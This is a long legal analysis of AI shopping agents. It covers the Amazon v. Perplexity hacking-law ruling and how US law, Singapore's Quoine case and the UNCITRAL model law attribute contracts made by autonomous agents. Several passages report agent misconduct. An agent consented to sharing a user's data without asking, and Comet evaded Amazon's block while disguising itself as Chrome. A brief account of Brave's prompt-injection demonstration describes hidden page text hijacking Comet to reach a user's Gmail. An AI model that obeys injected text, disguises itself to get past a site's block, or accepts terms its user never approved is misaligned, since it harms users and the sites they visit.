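The warnings mattered because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that brought people's social-network accounts together. Users gave Power access to their Facebook accounts, and its software caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block Power, but Power continued, and the court held it liable. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a platform may withdraw a company's permission even if users voluntarily shared their passwords, and the company's access is unauthorised if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter.

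Judge Maxine Chesney applied this rule on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The user's permission was not enough once Amazon had objected.

Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, and Chesney counted the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. A large company can meet this requirement fairly easily, because what it spends responding to the disputed visits counts toward the loss.

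Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains one side while a lawsuit continues and normally requires the other side to show it is likely to win. The injunction required Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy the customer data they had collected there. Comet could still visit the rest of the web. Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction proved wrong.

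This reasoning is persuasive if Perplexity entered Amazon's computers, because it had received warnings and evaded a block, much as Power did. But if the shopper entered them, permission is hardly in doubt, because Amazon lets customers into their own accounts. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a guest post on a technology-law blog, repeats McCarthy's earlier description of Chesney's order as a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the act to AI agents.

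The injunction never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for a week to give Perplexity time to appeal, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The appeals judges ask who came in

At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Stockopedia reports that Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent and remarked that lawmakers did not write the 1986 statute with AI in mind.

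Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, and the two other judges set the injunction aside on 4 August. They began with the meaning of "access" in *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The sergeant was allowed to use the database for work, and the Supreme Court held that using it for a bad purpose did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Access means entering a computer system or a part of one, and he had not entered any part that was off limits. Since *Van Buren*, lawyers have often asked whether a computer's gates are up or down for a particular person. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the outcome in Amazon's case depended on who went through the gate.

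On the judges' reading, users access Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and neither Perplexity nor the Assistant does so. They reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's computers, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not amount to access. They ruled out the Assistant because the act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the software is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

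Calling the Assistant a tool does not by itself settle who was using it to access Amazon's site. The judges cited a legal definition of "whoever" that includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one using the tool, as Amazon argued. The judges decided the point by treating the user as the one using it, because the user had asked for the shopping and the user's browser made the connection.

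The Ninth Circuit concluded that *Power Ventures* did not control the result in *Amazon v. Perplexity* because the court in the earlier case had spent most of its analysis on authorisation and had more or less assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. Power's own systems also sent messages to Facebook's platform without going through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

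The other precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, was a 2022 ruling by a federal trial court in California. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge found that the extension did not access Meta's servers. The Assistant does more because its clicks cause new requests. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the connection between the servers decided the case.

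| Case | What the software did | Whose computer contacted the site | Did the company access it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Sent messages through users' accounts | Power's | Yes, largely assumed |
| *BrandTotal* | Copied data that the site had already sent | The user's | No |
| *Perplexity* | Clicked and bought things in users' accounts | The user's | Probably not |

The Assistant resembles Power's software in what it does and BrandTotal's extension in how it connects, and the judges gave more weight to the second similarity.

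The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applied in this civil case because the same words of the act define both the crime and the civil claim. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges worried that if Perplexity were the intruder, users might be criminally liable for helping it gain access. They doubted that Congress meant to punish people for shopping with an AI agent.

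Their own answer leaves some of that risk, because it names the user as the person who accesses Amazon. For now, *Van Buren* protects ordinary customers fairly well, since people who may enter their own accounts don't break in merely by using them in a way that Amazon dislikes. The position would be less clear if Amazon wrote to a customer withdrawing permission to use the account and then found the customer's agent in it again. Eric Goldman asks in comments below McCarthy's post whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users, and the opinion does not resolve this.

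### Is clicking a button "causing" access?

Amazon also brought a claim under California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That law covers causing access as well as accessing, and its definition of access includes "causing input to" a computer. The judges agreed that this definition was broader than the federal one but rejected the claim, reasoning that the state law still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

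The decision is weakest on causation. When Perplexity's servers send an instruction to click "buy" and the Assistant clicks, both that instruction and the user's request cause the input that reaches Amazon. The word "cause" is not limited to one person, and an ordinary reader would probably say that Perplexity and the user both caused the order.

California's law covers only access without permission, so the judges could have reached the same result by holding that a customer's permission to use an account extends to the software the customer uses. That would have meant confronting *Power Ventures* directly. They avoided doing so by finding that Perplexity had not accessed anything.

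The non-profit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on the same state law. The ruling is unlikely to help OpenAI much, because no user had asked its models to visit Hugging Face and no user's browser made the connections.

### Amazon's arguments and those against it

Amazon mainly argued that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct where it goes on the site. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill function, which enters a stored address or card number. Amazon's argument is stronger, because autofill only types in what the user has chosen to store, while the Assistant may choose among forty printers.

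Amazon also has a strong argument about the block. Although shoppers decided to go to Amazon, Perplexity alone decided to release a version of Comet that got around the block, and probably few shoppers knew about it. That decision most resembles Power's conduct, but the judges did not need to weigh it once they had held that Perplexity never accessed the site. It might support a claim about Perplexity's own conduct better than one that treats every shopping trip as a break-in.

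Amazon's argument about fair dealing does not depend on hacking law. In September, an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to delivery apps, which tell restaurants who they are and which restaurants can decline to work with, and said that agents have the same obligations. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, but a restaurant usually can't stop a customer from sending a friend to collect a takeaway, and people disagree about whether an AI agent is more like the app or the friend.

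Amazon also said that Comet exposed its customers to attack. AI models can mistake text on a web page for instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. Educated Guesswork recounts a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing an attacker's instructions. The attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and obtained emails from their Gmail. The danger is real, but any browser with a serious security flaw can expose customers in similar ways, and Amazon doesn't usually sue over such flaws. The appeals judges found Amazon's evidence on security limited.

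The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's complaint that the Assistant makes shopping worse because it might not choose the best price or delivery option. They thought that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for that. Amazon has its own reasons for wanting people to see its pages, since some of the search results are advertisements.

Several organisations filed briefs supporting Perplexity. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is mainly about journalists and researchers. It explains that they study online platforms with automated tools, which often rely on users volunteering access to their accounts. If a platform's objection can override the user's consent, as it did in Chesney's ruling, a platform under investigation could use hacking law to stop the research.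 This is the strongest argument on Perplexity's side because it does not depend on approving of Perplexity's behaviour.

The digital-rights group EFF, joined by Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI, focuses on the word "access" in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). It argues that users operate the tool and that Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon. Others worried about the consequences for websites, and the publishers' association News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon.

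The judges were right not to extend a criminal hacking law to this dispute. Amazon can block agents, close accounts and sue under its terms, so it doesn't need a statute that also carries prison sentences. That doesn't mean Perplexity had no part in the visits.

### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling covers the word "access" in one federal law and its Californian counterpart, applied to one product on an early record. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. They did not rule on whether Amazon had authorised the visits or had lost $5,000, on tort claims (claims for wrongs such as interfering with someone's property or business), or on whether Perplexity would be accessing Amazon if it exercised a different degree of control over the agent. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate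 access through its terms of service.

In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit sided in 2022 with hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn, on the federal hacking claim. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken its agreement with LinkedIn, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. Perplexity could likewise win on the hacking claim and lose on another claim. Amazon's customers agree to its conditions, but whether Perplexity did is a question of contract formation.

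Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup warning that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

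The popup's wording is a sensible response to the August ruling, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon has to rely on what the user agreed to. Suing its own customers would be unpopular and closing their accounts would cost it sales, so Amazon may not want to go further than the notice.

On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin reports that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The appeals judges relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers and Amazon's never communicate directly. If the accusation concerns how Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon, and Amazon proves it, the judges' answer would lose its factual basis.

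### One printer, three designs

Suppose a shopper wants to buy a printer on Amazon for at most $150, and an AI agent needs 12 rounds of about five seconds each to find and order one. (These numbers are invented.) The same model makes the same choices in each of the three designs below, and only the place and time differ.

When a shopper watches the agent work in a browser window on their own laptop, as Comet is designed to allow, the court's reasoning implies that the shopper accesses Amazon. The shopper can also intervene. If the wrong printer appears in the basket after round eight, 20 seconds remain before the order goes through. Reading the basket takes perhaps ten seconds and closing the window two, so an attentive shopper can stop the order in time.

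**A browser on the developer's servers.** The shopper types the same request into a phone. The developer runs a browser on its own computers that is logged in to the shopper's Amazon account and contacts Amazon directly. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both think such direct contact could change the result, and the design is much like Power's. The developer therefore probably accesses Amazon, though no court has applied the August ruling to such an agent.

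The developer has a decent counter-argument in *Cablevision*, a case Goldman brings up. The company in that case recorded television programmes on its machines when customers pressed a button, and the court held that the customers made the copies. By the same reasoning, a shopper who types a request might be the one who accesses the website.

Whether the shopper can intervene now depends on the developer. If the phone shows each step and has a working stop button, the shopper has the same 20 seconds as before. If it shows only a spinning wheel, the shopper would have to change the Amazon password to lock the agent out, which would probably take longer.

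Perplexity's orders in 2024 were a more extreme case. According to Kaba, the company used Amazon accounts that it managed itself, so the account did not even identify the customer to Amazon. It would be hard to argue that those customers accessed Amazon's site.

**A scheduled agent on the user's computer.** On Monday the shopper tells the agent to check a particular printer every hour and buy it if the price falls below $120, then leaves the laptop running. Over a week the agent visits Amazon 168 times, mostly while nobody is watching. At 3 a.m. on Thursday the price falls below $120 and the agent places the order.

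The traffic takes the same route as in the first design, so on the court's reasoning the shopper probably accessed Amazon while asleep. The judges left room for a different answer about more autonomous agents, but it isn't clear whether by autonomy they meant acting unsupervised or having more to decide. This agent acts unsupervised but has less to decide than the first one, because the shopper named the shop, the product and the price, and the agent had only to wait.

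| Design | Whose computer contacts Amazon | Who accesses, on the court's reasoning | Can the shopper intervene before the order? | Can the developer set limits beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own browser, user watching | Shopper's | Shopper | Yes | Yes |
| Browser on the developer's servers | Developer's | Probably the developer | Only if the developer makes it possible | Yes |
| Scheduled agent on the user's computer | Shopper's | Probably the shopper | No, the shopper is asleep | Yes |

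The last column is the same in every row because the developer's servers choose the clicks in all three designs. The developer could program those servers never to press "buy" without the shopper's approval. It would be exercising control in advance, since no employee is likely to watch a particular printer order as it happens.

Amazon also has some power in all three cases, because it can refuse a request, cancel an order before it ships or close an account. To refuse only the agents, it has to recognise them, which is why it asked for a label. Perplexity's choice to send Chrome's user-agent string therefore weakened the only other party that might have stopped an order. The appeals judges did not resolve the dispute over the string.

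### Does the route of the traffic show who is in control?

The route of the connection has advantages as a test. Engineers can establish it from server logs, and a company can know in advance how the test will apply to it. The test also fits the idea of entry in *Van Buren*, because the computer that makes the connection is the one that most literally enters. It usually identifies someone with real control, since a person sitting at the browser can close it.

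But the route changes when a company moves a browser from one building to another, even if nobody gains or loses any control. Suppose a developer-run browser shows the shopper every page and has a good stop button. As in the first design, the shopper gives the same instruction, the same model chooses the same clicks, and the shopper has the same 20 seconds. On the court's reasoning, the shopper in the first design accesses Amazon, but the one using the developer-run browser probably doesn't. The watching shopper and the sleeping shopper both access Amazon through their own laptops, although only the watching shopper could have prevented the order.

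The route cannot be the whole test, even on the judges' own view. Most of the computers that Morris's worm entered received it from other infected machines, not from a computer Morris was using. If the connecting computer determined who accessed what, the owners of the machines that passed the worm on would have been the intruders. Nobody considers them intruders, because they hadn't asked the worm to do anything.

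The Reddit page in Brave's demonstration raises the same problem. The user's browser opened the user's email at the attacker's direction. A rule based only on the route would treat the victim as the person who accessed the mailbox, and it might excuse the attacker, who did not need to connect to Gmail.

So the August ruling must rest on two facts together: the shopper's browser made the connection, and the shopper had asked for the visit. The second better explains why the result seems fair. "Access" means entry, and the shopper decided to go to Amazon, even though Perplexity's servers mostly decided what to do there. A court that took this view would probably find that the shopper accessed the site in all three designs, as long as the shopper had chosen the shop. It would have more trouble with a request such as "buy me a printer", which leaves the choice of shop to the agent.

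To decide who could have stopped an unwanted order, a court would have to look at what the user could see, whether the stop button worked, and whether the developer had required approval before payment. Even a good test of who chose to enter the website would not settle that question. Those facts could still matter in a tort claim, where judges can ask whether each party took reasonable care and can hold more than one responsible. Courts have little room to consider them when interpreting the word "access" in a criminal statute.

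For now, the ruling gives companies a reason to consider how their agents connect to websites. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. This may help users, because a browser on their own screen is easier to watch and close than one in a data centre. But a company could follow this advice and still let an agent run unattended all night on a shopper's laptop. The shopper would still count as the one who accessed the site, even though the company chose every click.

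## Contracts made by programs while nobody is watching

When an AI agent places an order, the operator in contract law is whoever the law treats as having made or accepted the offer. This is a separate question from who accessed the shop's website. Judges and legislators have thought about contracts made by computers for decades, because firms let computers order stock from each other long before AI agents existed.

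Suppose Elena runs an accountancy firm with eight staff. On Sunday evening she tells an AI agent to buy 10 printers for no more than $150 each, and goes to bed. At 2:00 the agent orders 100 printers from a wholesaler at $150 each. The wholesaler's sales program accepts within a second and charges the firm's card $15,000. A lorry leaves with the printers at 6:00, an hour before Elena wakes. The wholesaler's records show that her firm has never bought more than two printers at once, but nobody at either firm looks at the order before the lorry leaves.

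### How US law lets programs agree

The main US rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds to electronic records without an individual's review. Elena's AI agent and the wholesaler's sales program both fit this definition.

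Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or checked the terms. According to the drafters' official comments, nobody can escape a contract merely because no human intended it when the programs made it, since the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine".

The reference to terms matters because an agent may agree to more than its user intended. The web-agent company TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising. It had concluded that the subscription required this, and it did not check with the user. Under section 14, the user's ignorance of that consent would not by itself prevent a contract, but ordinary contract law would still determine which terms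 the contract included.

The drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic trade and leave the rest of contract law alone. Section 14 therefore establishes that the two programs could make a contract for 100 printers, but not that the order was Elena's or that she has to keep to it.

### Whose order was it?

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the official comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer that reorders stock when supplies run low. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine".

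In 1999 the firm that used a program to make contracts had usually programmed it too. If a shop's computer reordered paper whenever stock fell below 20 boxes, someone at the shop had chosen that number. Elena uses her AI agent, but a developer programmed it, and she and the developer may want different things. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that programs its agent to prefer a particular seller even when that seller's goods are not the best value for the user.

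A prefatory note to the act resolves this by stating that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine". That is a sensible answer for the wholesaler, which received an order from Elena's firm and charged the firm's card. The developer was not trying to buy printers. Elena might still try to recover her loss from the developer, but Proskauer found that the makers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for their products' actions and required users to cover claims arising from use of the products. A court may refuse to enforce such terms if the developer hid them or they are unconscionable.

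The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't specify when an action is attributable. According to TinyFish, a Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left this to the common law. E-SIGN generally gives way to the uniform act in states that have adopted it, so the condition matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature statute does not mention electronic agents.

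### Can someone agree to an order they could not predict?

Courts in common-law countries judge agreement mainly by appearances. Since the English case *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), people have been bound if their behavior would lead a reasonable person to believe they were agreeing, whatever they privately intended. In *Spirits in the Material World*, Kerr (1999) argues that this reasoning works for a vending machine, because its owner has decided exactly what it offers. Kerr thinks it fails when software initiates an offer that its user neither knew about nor predicted, because the user has done nothing that a reasonable person would take for agreement to that offer.

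The difficulty with this argument is that the wholesaler cannot see what Elena predicted. It sees an order from her firm's account, paid for with her firm's card. Letting a program use both is conduct that a seller can reasonably take as a sign that the firm stands behind the orders. TinyFish reports that the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that someone who deploys an AI agent to make contracts cannot escape them by pleading ignorance. Kerr's argument is much stronger when the seller had reason to think something had gone wrong, because a reasonable seller would then have stopped believing that the buyer agreed.

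Kerr also cites another scholar, Karnow, who argues that the case for liability fails when nobody could have prevented the harm except by giving up such software altogether. Elena could have prevented it and still used the software. She capped the price of each printer but not the total, and a spending limit of $2,000 would have blocked the order.

The drafters of the uniform act had heard a proposal that would have helped users more. TinyFish describes a preliminary memorandum from a working group that treated an agent's operations as its user's acts but kept defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final act contains no such list, although parts of it do similar work:

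- **Hijacking.** An order that a thief sends from Elena's account is not her act, and the official comments mention evidence that a hacker intervened. Prompt injection is harder, because the agent is still Elena's while it follows an attacker's text.
- **Malfunction.** The act's error rule and the general law of mistake cover this.
- **Unpredictable operation.** There is no defence for this. The comments acknowledge that programs may one day have "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

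The last comment lets judges adapt the law to AI agents but doesn't explain how. A judge could read it as a reason to treat an AI agent like any other tool or to treat it differently.

### Ten printers become a hundred

The official comments to section 10, the error rule, use an example much like Elena's, in which a buyer who wants 100 widgets ends up ordering 1,000. The result depends on how the extra zero got there:

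| How 10 became 100 | Rule | Can the buyer cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer typed 100 into the wholesaler's own order page, which gave no chance to correct it | Section 10(2) | Yes, with prompt notice and the goods returned unused |
| The number changed in transmission, and the wholesaler skipped a checking procedure that both sides had agreed to use | Section 10(1) | Yes, if the procedure would have caught it |
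| The buyer's AI agent misread the instruction | Section 10(3) | Only if the law of mistake allows it |

Section 10(2) protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It applies only if the program gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error, so a shop can protect itself by showing a confirmation page. The individual must notify the shop promptly after learning of the error, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. The shop cannot exclude the rule in its terms.

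Elena made no error, so this protection doesn't cover her. The comments limit it to human mistakes and treat a mistake by the program as a system error, which usually falls under the law of mistake. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a post by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, suggests a broader reading of the section, under which individuals may avoid purchases made by a shopping agent if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That would be a good rule for users, but it is hard to reconcile with the comments.

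If Elena had mistyped 100 in her instruction to the agent, the error would have been hers, but section 10(2) applies only to errors made in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The comments treat a program as the tool of whoever employs it, which makes the agent hers. She could reply that the agent is the developer's because the developer runs it on its own servers. Even if a judge agreed, the act would require her to notify the developer, which is not a party to the sale.

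If the wholesaler's website shows a confirmation page and Elena's agent clicks through it, the wholesaler has provided the opportunity the act describes, even though no human saw the page.

Elena therefore has to rely on the law of mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if it concerns a basic assumption, has a serious effect, and is not a risk that side took on. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

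The wholesaler will argue that Elena took the risk by giving an agent her card without a total limit. She will answer that a salesperson who saw an eight-person firm order 100 printers would have phoned to check. Both arguments are reasonable, but no salesperson saw the order. Before a court can decide what the wholesaler had reason to know, it must decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes the sale.

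### Ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices without human involvement. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of the software, included a fail-safe price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The program would use this price when the exchange had too few other orders for it to calculate one.

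On April 19, 2017, when one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin, an oversight by Quoine stopped its trading program from placing orders. Those orders had made up most of the market, so hardly any were left. Quoine's system then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans, and it automatically bought ether to close their positions. It bought from B2C2's program, which was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each. Without anyone on either side approving the trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether would have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

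Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had been mistaken and would never have knowingly paid 250 times the market price.

In Singapore, as in the US, one side's mistake matters mainly if the other side knew of it or should have known. The same court had applied this rule in 2005, after a website mistakenly listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66. It held that the buyers could not enforce their orders because they knew the price was a mistake. Those buyers were people, and the judges could infer what they knew from their emails and phone calls.

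A program set B2C2's prices, and because a program can't know anything, four of the five judges looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. The software was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, so it could only do what Boonen had written it to do. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, when writing the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Anything he learned before the trade would also count, so a programmer who later discovers that the program could profit from such mistakes and leaves it running is not protected.

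The majority found that Boonen had chosen the figure to protect B2C2 when its program lacked the information to set a price, and not to set a trap. The judges also considered that the customers had not been mistaken about any term of the contracts, since they received ether at the stated price. At most, they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would always keep prices near the market rate. Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

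Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made little sense to look for knowledge in what a programmer had in mind long before the trades. He would have considered what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Any such trader would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

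The majority's rule is predictable, because a trader who programs honestly can keep every bargain the program makes. But it has the unattractive effect of making a programmer who never thinks about other people's errors safer than one who does, because the second may be found to have anticipated the mistake. Mance's rule gives a fairer result when a trade is made at 250 times the market price. It is harder to apply at twice the market price, which could reflect a mistake or just a bad trade, and a trader would not know for some time whether the bargain was secure.

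If a court applied the majority's approach to Elena's order, it would look at what the person who wrote the wholesaler's sales program knew. That person probably set it to accept any order with a valid card for goods in stock, without thinking about misread quantities, so Elena would have to keep the printers. She is better placed than Quoine's customers in one respect, because the number of printers is a term of the contract, but that helps her only if the programmer knew or should have known about such mistakes.

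Under Mance's approach, she would have a chance, because a reasonable salesperson with the firm's order history would have been suspicious. But 100 printers at the normal price is a much less obvious mistake than ether at 250 times its value, and the salesperson would have suspected a mistake without knowing there was one.

### When nobody wrote the number

In *Quoine*, a person had typed the price of 10 into the program. Suppose B2C2 had instead told an AI agent to trade ether profitably, and the agent had chosen that price itself. The developer's engineers would have trained a general model, probably without ever having heard of Quoine, and the person at B2C2 would have written one sentence. A court that looked for a programmer's knowledge of the mistake would find that nobody had it, and such trades would almost always stand.

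This would let a firm keep the proceeds when its agent learned to profit from other people's errors, as long as nobody had asked for that or noticed it. TinyFish reports that the Singapore judges explicitly limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court could take a different approach.

A court could look at the state of mind of whoever gave the agent its instructions, but that person may have known as little as Elena. It could also use the agent's records, since many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work. Suppose the wholesaler's sales program is also an AI agent and writes "eight-person firm, 100 printers, probably a typo" before accepting the order. If a court ignored the note because software cannot know things, the wholesaler would be better off than if a human salesperson had written it. It seems fairer to hold the wholesaler to what its agent recorded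 as well as what its agent agreed to. But firms might then keep fewer records, and an AI model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

Mance's approach avoids much of this difficulty because it does not depend on a programmer. A court can consider what a reasonable salesperson would have concluded from the order and the customer's history, whether the seller used a fixed rule, an AI agent or a person.

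### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024) wrote its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with AI in mind. The model law covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, whether or not its behaviour is deterministic. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider adopting it.

Under Article 7, if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for attributing their systems' actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can deny that attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Other rules of law determine the consequences of attribution.

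The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the model law explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, in light of all the circumstances. It lists five factors that may be relevant:

| Factor | Who it points to for Elena's order |
|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | Elena's firm, which gave the agent the task and the card |
| Who controlled the system's settings and the action | Partly Elena, who set the instruction, and partly the developer, which determines how the agent reads it |
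| Who benefits from the action | Elena's firm, which gets the printers |
| The nature and purpose of the contract | Elena's firm, which needed office equipment |
| Trade usage and the parties' past practice | Elena's firm, an existing customer of the wholesaler |

Control is only one factor, and Elena's limited control does not change the result. She also did not need to know about each step the agent took.

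In the guide, "operator" means whoever runs the software, such as a platform that offers it as a service, and Article 7 does not depend on who that is. UNCITRAL wrote its earlier texts on the assumption that the parties to a contract ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. In the new one, it assumes that they may use a third party's system over which they have limited control. The drafters considered requiring the operator to ensure that a system complied with the law, but dropped the idea as they turned their attention to the contracting parties. Instead, under Article 10, a party's use of an automated system does not by itself excuse a breach of the law.

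So the drafters named the user, although they recognised that the user may be unable to correct the software. This is defensible because Article 7 only establishes whose order it was. The wholesaler needs to know who its customer is, and it cannot find out how Elena and the developer divided control. The model law does not affect any claim Elena has against the developer.

### A surprise that the seller should have noticed

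Article 8 could still free Elena from the order. It prevents the wholesaler from relying on an action that Elena could not reasonably have expected, if the wholesaler knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't expect it. The whole article is optional because some of the drafters thought that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with that law.

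Elena can probably meet the first condition, since few people expect an agent to multiply a plain number by ten. The wholesaler might point to a warning in the developer's documentation that the agent sometimes misreads quantities. According to the guide, such information can be relevant but need not be decisive, because the user might not readily understand it. The condition will become harder to meet as the public learns more about the errors that AI agents make.

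The second condition is close to Mance's approach. Elena only has to show what a reasonable firm in the wholesaler's position ought to have known, not what the wholesaler's programmer was thinking. Her firm's order history is good evidence of that. Whether it is enough depends on how much checking one can expect from a firm that has automated its sales.

Three versions of the wholesaler case show how much depends on the seller. In the first, Elena is a new customer with no order history. The second is the original case. In the third, the wholesaler's programmer has set the program to accept any order 50 times a customer's usual size and ship it immediately, knowing that such an order could only be a mistake.

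| Rule | New customer | Customer who never bought more than two | Program designed to profit from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law of mistake | Probably bound | Uncertain, because it is unclear whose knowledge counts | Probably free |
| *Quoine*, majority | Bound | Probably bound | Probably free |
| *Quoine*, dissent | Probably bound | Possibly free | Free |
| UNCITRAL, Article 8 | Probably bound | Probably free | Free |

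In a country that enacted the model law without Article 8, Elena would depend on that country's own law of mistake.

For Elena, Article 8 has two weaknesses. First, it stops the wholesaler from relying on the order but doesn't reduce the order from 100 printers to 10. A court might conclude that no contract exists, and Elena would get her $15,000 back but have no printers. Second, the article applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", whereas firms cannot contract out of the US error rule. The wholesaler could exclude Article 8 in its standard terms, and Elena's agent might have accepted those terms with the order at 2:00, giving up her protection against its own mistake. If she were buying for herself, consumer law would probably limit such a term, and the model law leaves consumer protection in place.

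### Contract terms for firms that cannot wait

States seem to have been slow to take up the model law. In their draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, dated 28 May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner assume that legislation will take time because lawmakers have more urgent priorities. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, had become law in more than 90 states by 2024.

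The draft offers terms that businesses could put in their own contracts in the meantime. Two firms could include them in a framework agreement covering all their later orders, or an online marketplace could include them in its rules. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules, is preparing the terms with UNCITRAL and had not yet approved this version.

The basic term is the same as Article 7, so each side bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties then choose what counts as an "unexpected outcome". Suppose that Elena's firm and the wholesaler have a framework agreement that allows automated orders of up to 500 items:

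| Definition of an unexpected outcome | Is the order for 100 printers unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Outside the limits or purposes stated in the contract | No, because 100 is below 500 |
| Not reasonable for the parties to expect | Arguable, given the firm's size and history |
| Different from the limits or objectives that the user set | Yes, because Elena set a quantity of 10 |

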